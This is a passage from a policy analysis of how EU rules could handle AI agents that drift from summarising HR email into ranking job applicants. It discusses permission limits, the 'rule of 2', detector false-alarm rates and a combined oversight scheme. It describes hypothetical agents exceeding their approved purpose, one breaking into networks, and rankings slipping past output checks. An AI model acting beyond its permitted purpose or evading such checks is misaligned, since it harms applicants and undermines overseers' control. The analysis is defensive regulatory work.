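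Schnurr's proposed periodic check on small updates would also help with function creep if it covered changes in how staff use an agent. The HR team moved in small steps from summaries to a sorted table, and a review comparing the table with the original approval would probably have revealed the change. Schnurr warns that such reviews would add to companies' burdens, and he would generally keep routine updates outside the regime.

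The recommendations are weakest on drift. Schnurr asks the AI Office to say how responsibility should be divided when an agent's purpose emerges from its own behaviour, but does not propose a division. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and all three could benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the content, and the case for leaving routine updates alone is reasonable regardless of their interests.

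### Permissions as a stand-in for purpose

Connecting an agent to a mailbox creates a record with a date and a name, while a change of purpose often leaves no such record. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent must be enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that summarises email should instead get a connection that can read messages but cannot send or delete them. It can also receive credentials for a single action.

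Nannini and colleagues recommend these restrictions mainly for cybersecurity. They also tell suppliers of general agents either to exclude high-risk uses by contract and technical means, or to design for the strictest tier they can foresee. A legislator could go further and bar an agent from accessing applicant records until someone had completed a high-risk assessment for hiring. That rule is an inference from export licensing, and Nannini and colleagues do not propose it.

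The rule would counter drift, because an agent without access to CVs cannot rank them. It would also settle when the assessment happens, which would be before the first application. An authority could check compliance from a list of connections without reading anyone's mail.

It would, however, apply to many harmless uses. Employers that never rank applicants would have to pay for an assessment or answer their letters by hand. It would also miss an HR officer who drags 42 CVs from her desktop into the agent's window. Once the agent has legitimate access, the same permission covers both summaries and rankings. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of security research that found current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with permissions they properly hold.

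Narrower permissions would solve part of this. To acknowledge an application, an agent needs the applicant's name, address and vacancy, but not the CV. An employer could have ordinary software extract those three items and pass only them to the agent. This works for tasks that someone can define in advance, but less well for a general assistant that is useful because it can read everything. It would also be expensive for a supplier whose customers connect hundreds of different tools, because the necessary infrastructure is not available off the shelf, according to Nannini and colleagues.

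The Spanish data protection authority has adopted a simpler test, the "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. Nannini and colleagues trace the idea to Simon Willison's warning about data theft, which Meta later adapted for agents. An office agent that reads strangers' applications and sends interview invitations on its own probably combines all three, so a person would have to oversee it. But if the agent only saves a ranking for the HR officer to read, it arguably takes no autonomous action that affects anyone. The test would therefore prevent the worst form of the office agent's drift, but not the more ordinary shift into ranking applicants.

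### A catch-all for agents

A catch-all for agents would cover serious uses that the AI Act's list and its rules for models may miss. The design in the table is an inference from export control, and neither Nannini and colleagues nor Schnurr proposed it.

| Element | Export control | Catch-all for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | The same weapons, attacks on other people's computers, and covert surveillance for repression |
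| Knowledge | In the US, includes awareness of a high probability | The same, about a particular customer |
| Red flag | A buyer declines installation that the price includes | A customer cannot show that a network's owner agreed to a test |
| Notice | An authority tells the exporter that it needs a licence | An authority names an account and a suspected use |
| Result | The exporter waits for a decision | The provider pauses that activity and reports it |

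The duties would apply to companies of any size that host an agent. A signed agreement from the network's owner would normally be enough to clear the red flag for the security agent.

Notices would need to be more limited than the one that closed Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to every foreign user. A notice could name the customer and the suspected use, and lapse after 30 days unless the authority gave reasons that a court could review. The authority could then act quickly on secret information without controlling a whole product through a rule about use.

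The catch-all would usually come too late to stop the security agent's break-in, which is better prevented by limiting the addresses the agent can reach. It also fails if someone downloads an open model and runs it privately, because no provider can see what the model does. Putting a duty on the user as well, as the American controls on what US persons may do suggest, would partly address this. Attackers would ignore the duty, but companies that knowingly supported them might comply.

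For hiring, only the notice would be useful. If an authority learned of a ranking through a complaint, it could write to both the employer and the supplier, and neither could then deny knowing about the ranking.

### The false-alarm problem

Triggers based on actions need a way to find the relevant actions among many harmless ones. Suppose a supplier's customers run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, enter a listed use. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are illustrative, but they would be respectable for a detector that has to interpret office work.

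The detector finds 950 of the 1,000 listed uses. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless sessions, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of sessions that enter a listed use, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions it flags. The table changes one rate at a time.

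| Change | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Detector catches 99% of listed uses | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1% of sessions enter a listed use | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.01% of sessions enter a listed use | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Catching more of the listed uses barely improves the result, because nearly all the flags come from harmless sessions. Reducing false flags or looking where listed uses are common helps much more.

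If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, review in the original scenario takes about 1,820 hours, or nearly two hours for every real case found. The supplier needs roughly one full-time reviewer if the million sessions cover a year, and about 230 if they cover a day.

The harm to privacy is just as large. A stranger would look through 9,990 sessions in which nothing was wrong, some of them containing medical letters or legal advice. The supplier could instead send each flag to the customer, whose own staff may already see the documents. But a customer that finds about ten false alarms for every real one will soon stop opening them. False flags also accumulate. If the errors are independent, an employer with 500 harmless sessions can expect five false flags and has less than a 1% chance of receiving none. A rule that imposed duties after one flag would therefore soon cover almost every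 regular customer.

A flag that is right 8.7% of the time might give a supplier grounds for suspicion, but it does not make a listed use highly probable. Such a flag alone should therefore not meet the knowledge standard.

Combining the detector with permissions makes it much more useful. Suppose only 20,000 of the million sessions have access to records about applicants, staff, students or borrowers, and these contain 900 of the 1,000 listed uses. If the detector runs only on those sessions, it makes 855 correct flags and 191 false ones, so 82% are correct. Reviewing them takes about 174 hours. However, the detector misses 145 listed uses instead of 50, because it never examines sessions in which someone pasted in the documents. That seems a good tradeoff for hiring, but it might not be for attacks on computers, where one missed case can do enormous damage.

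### The office agent under a combined rule

The most promising combination for the office agent is to use permissions to decide where to look, check the agent's output for rankings, and periodically review for function creep. The inventory and the technical limits come from Nannini and colleagues, and the review adapts Schnurr's proposal. The closed connection and the authority's notice are inferences from export control, and the time limits are illustrative.

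| When | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Supplier | List the agent's tools and data, mark connections that could expose applicants, and test whether the agent stays within its declared limits |
| Step 1: staff summarise documents | No one | Nothing further |
| Step 2: an administrator connects the HR mailbox | Company | Choose "correspondence" or "hiring" and name a person responsible |
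| Step 3: an HR officer says "deal with the applications" | HR officer | Confirm what she wants if the agent asks; in correspondence mode it may only acknowledge, file and schedule |
| Step 4: the agent starts to rank candidates | Supplier's software, then the person responsible | Hold the ranking at once; delete it or request hiring mode within two working days |
| Every six months | Company | Compare what the agent does with the choice made at step 2 |
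| After a credible complaint | Authority | Send a notice to the company and the supplier, which must close the connection until they answer |

Hiring mode would be available only after a high-risk assessment. If the supplier offered this mode, it would be the provider and could do the assessment once for all its customers. The employer would remain a deployer, with duties such as telling applicants about the system. This is better than making the employer the provider of software it did not build and cannot document. If the supplier chose not to offer hiring mode, its customers would have only correspondence mode.

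At step 4, the acknowledgements would continue but the ranking would be held. If the person responsible released it without an assessment, the company would have chosen the new purpose, and the choice would be on record. The supplier would receive the account name and the time but no CV. After a second such release, the supplier would have to close the connection. Nobody would need to decide whether the vague instruction had meant a ranking, because the same duty would apply whether the agent had been reassigned or had drifted.

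Some rankings would still get through. The agent might write, "I would start with Ms Novak", which a check for numbered lists would miss. The HR officer might paste the CVs into an ordinary session because hiring mode was slow to arrive. A company might also choose correspondence mode, ask for neutral summaries and make its own shortlist from them, but the Act already allows that kind of preparatory help.

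The European Commission could issue guidance that accepts tested limits as good evidence that a supplier has excluded hiring, and that treats the release of a held ranking as a change of purpose. Requiring the closed connection and the holding of rankings would take legislation, because suppliers of agents outside the high-risk tier have no such duties now. In the meantime, a supplier could build both voluntarily, which would support its exclusion of hiring better than a sentence in its terms of service.
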